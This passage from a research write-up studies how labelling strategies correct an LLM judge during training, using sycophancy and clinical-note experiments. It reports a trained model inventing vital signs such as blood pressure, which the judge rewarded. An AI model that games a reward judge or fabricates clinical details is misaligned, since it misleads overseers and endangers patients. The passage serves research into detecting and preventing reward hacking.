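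The error rates follow closely from the design. The 256 draws gave each question about 4.4 labels, and a wrong answer stayed overrated until it received one. The chance that it never did is about 87% if 3.1% of draws are wrong answers, and about 5% if half are. Multiplying the uncorrected error of 37.7% by these chances gives 33% and 1.8%, close to the measured results. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label source well, but it does not test whether real training would reach the calculated policy.

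It also assumes that a label applies whenever the same answer to the same question appears. When a label corrected the score for only one ordering of the answer choices, 64 envelope labels reduced the error to 27.7% instead of 20.3%. Missed errors did more harm at higher pressure. At β = 8, 64 envelope labels still left the error at 47%, down from 90%.

### Invented vital signs in clinical notes

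The clinical experiment trained a full language model, Qwen3-4B, to write notes from transcripts of medical visits. Qwen3-8B judged whether the notes were complete, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements, including vital signs such as blood pressure and temperature. It gave credit for vital signs even when Qwen3-4B had made them up.

In one visit, the clinician said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal". The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other exact values. The judge gave the note full marks, but GPT-5.6 Terra, which provided the true reward in this experiment, counted six invented values and rated it 0.5 out of 1.

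The researchers gave eight labelled notes, with their transcripts and both sets of scores, to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote the judge's rubric. It had to justify every substantive change with a disagreement in those notes. The notes came either from the reference model or, by rejection sampling, from the envelope. To get the envelope notes, the researchers first trained the reference model for 64 updates against the original judge.

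Each corrected judge then ranked the same pool of 256 notes written by the reference model. The researchers selected 32 pairs from these rankings and used them to train the reference model with DPO. They repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds and evaluated 192 notes from new visits for each combination of label source and training length.

| Training updates | Quality, reference-model labels | Quality, envelope labels | Three or more invented vital signs, reference-model labels | Three or more invented vital signs, envelope labels |
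|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 128 updates, the difference in quality was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope labels prevented most of the damage, but the resulting notes scored only 0.007 higher than the untrained model's, which is well within the margin of error.

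The rewritten rubrics may explain why the results differed. All six added rules against unsupported claims, but the three based on envelope labels gave the lowest score for any invented numeric vital sign, while the three based on reference-model labels only capped or reduced the score. In one of the reference-model rubrics, a note with invented vital signs could still earn 1 point for that element, while a note that left it out earned 0.

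Each seed produced only one rubric per label source, so the effect of the labels is hard to separate from chance differences in how GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rules. Training also varied between runs. After 64 updates with the first seed's rubrics, severe fabrication appeared in 13 of 64 notes with reference-model labels and none of 64 with envelope labels. In two more training runs with the same rubrics, the counts were 15 of 128 and 10 of 128 respectively, a much smaller difference.

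The results also depend on quality scores from GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model in the same family as the one that rewrote the rubrics. The two may share blind spots, and physicians might rank the notes differently. The count of invented vital signs is more reliable than the quality score because anyone can check a vital sign against the transcript.

An earlier version of the experiment produced the same pattern with different models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote the notes, and Claude Opus 4.8 both rated them and rewrote the rubric. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 0.8% to 22.1% after training against the original judge. It was 17.4% with reference-model labels and 0.2% with envelope labels. This version had 1,600 notes for each condition but only one seed.

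### Would the judge-optimised model's outputs do as well?

To see how much the envelope's weights contribute, Dandapanthula and colleagues also labelled the judge-optimised model's outputs without any rejection.

At the clinical experiment's acceptance rate of about 80%, the envelope is within a total variation distance of 0.2 of the judge-optimised model, and the two methods selected 17 of the same 24 notes. These are the results after 64 updates, including a version of the envelope with a 50% acceptance target:

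| Source of the eight labels | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.589 | 29 |
| Envelope, 50% accepted | 0.630 | 11 |
| Envelope, 80% accepted | 0.666 | 4 |
| Judge-optimised model | 0.680 | 1 |

Results improved as the labels came closer to plain samples from the judge-optimised model, though the quality differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. However, the judge-optimised labels led to about one fewer unsupported claim per note than the 80% envelope, and the 95% interval for that difference excludes zero. The clinical experiment is therefore good evidence for labelling what training against the judge produces, but it does not support the envelope's weights.

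The form of the weights may explain this. When notes are long, the sampler mainly rejects the most probable ones, and a note's probability depends heavily on its length and wording, which have little to do with whether the judge has overrated it.

The weights helped more in the sycophancy experiment. After 256 labels, the error was 4.8% with judge-optimised outputs and 2.1% with the envelope. With a smaller, 9-billion-parameter judge, the errors were 3.3% and 2.3%. Outputs from the reference model left the error above 33% with either judge.

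With the smaller judge, collecting every label took 450 draws from the envelope and at least 3,960 from the judge-optimised model. That gap exaggerates the practical difference, because the judge-optimised model often gave the wrong answers, so many of the extra draws went towards labels for correct answers, which the judge's instructions already scored at 0.

The envelope helped most clearly in the simulation where the judge overrated four bad outputs by different amounts. At β = 2, the judge-optimised model gives the most overrated output about 99.7% of the time, so its samples rarely include the other three. If labels correct the judge's score for that output, training can still exploit the next most overrated one. Labelling this model's samples left regret above 3.4 at every label budget, and mixing in samples from the reference model did not help. Labelling samples from the envelope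 reduced regret to below 0.2.

The envelope is also hard to sample in this case. With one good output, rejection sampling would need about 13 million draws for each accepted output. The fine-tuning method would avoid these repeated draws, but only if it can be made to work for language models.

### Retraining in rounds

Iterated retraining can find such errors one at a time. In the same simulation with one good output, after the most overrated output is corrected, the retrained model gives the second most overrated output about 96% of the time. Correcting that one raises the third to 49%, and correcting the third leaves the fourth at about 5%. A developer could fix all four with a small batch of labels after each round, but would need five training runs.

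Wolf and colleagues found that the reference model was the most reliable starting point for each round. When each round continued from the previous round's model, a model that had become overoptimised did not recover, even with a newly trained reward model. Averaging its weights with those of an earlier model helped on average, but did not fix the worst runs.

More frequent retraining can save many labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on comparisons made by a larger reward model instead of people. Retraining from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons worked better than collecting all the comparisons from the starting model. Shorter intervals help more but require more training runs, so the researchers also tested a method that updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

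Asghari and colleagues' best method also chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, it drew 16 responses from the current model and used 100 small networks to predict which response in each pair people would prefer. It then requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result of 200,000 comparisons collected from the starting model. They project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but that figure is an extrapolation.

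The method measures success by how often the larger reward model prefers the new policy's responses to the starting model's. It does not use an uncertainty set or limit worst-case regret. It considers only responses sampled from the current policy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that such sampling may never find the best response if the policy rarely gives it.

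This is why, in the earlier example with plain and ornate answers, a developer could keep labelling the judge-optimised model's outputs and still miss the underrated plain answer. Labelling the reference model's outputs would reveal it immediately, so a developer who starts with those labels and keeps them in later rounds is protected against this kind of error.

Zhao and colleagues analyse a two-stage procedure that combines labels in this way. Once the first batch has estimated every reward to within 1/β, no policy between the final model and the ideal one can give a response more than about 55 times as often as the intermediate model does, so plain samples from the intermediate model are enough for the second batch. In the simulation with four different errors, the judge was off by 2.5 to 9 points, far more than the 1/β = 0.5 allowed at β = 2.

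For long responses, the evidence so far favours combining labels from the reference model with labels from the judge-optimised model, then retraining if new errors appear. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends collecting a small set of true labels on each new policy and recalibrating the judge if its scores no longer match them, which suits this approach. In the clinical experiment, 20 notes from the model trained for 128 updates with reference-model labels would have had about a 99% chance of including a severe fabrication, compared with 28% for 20 notes from the untrained model.
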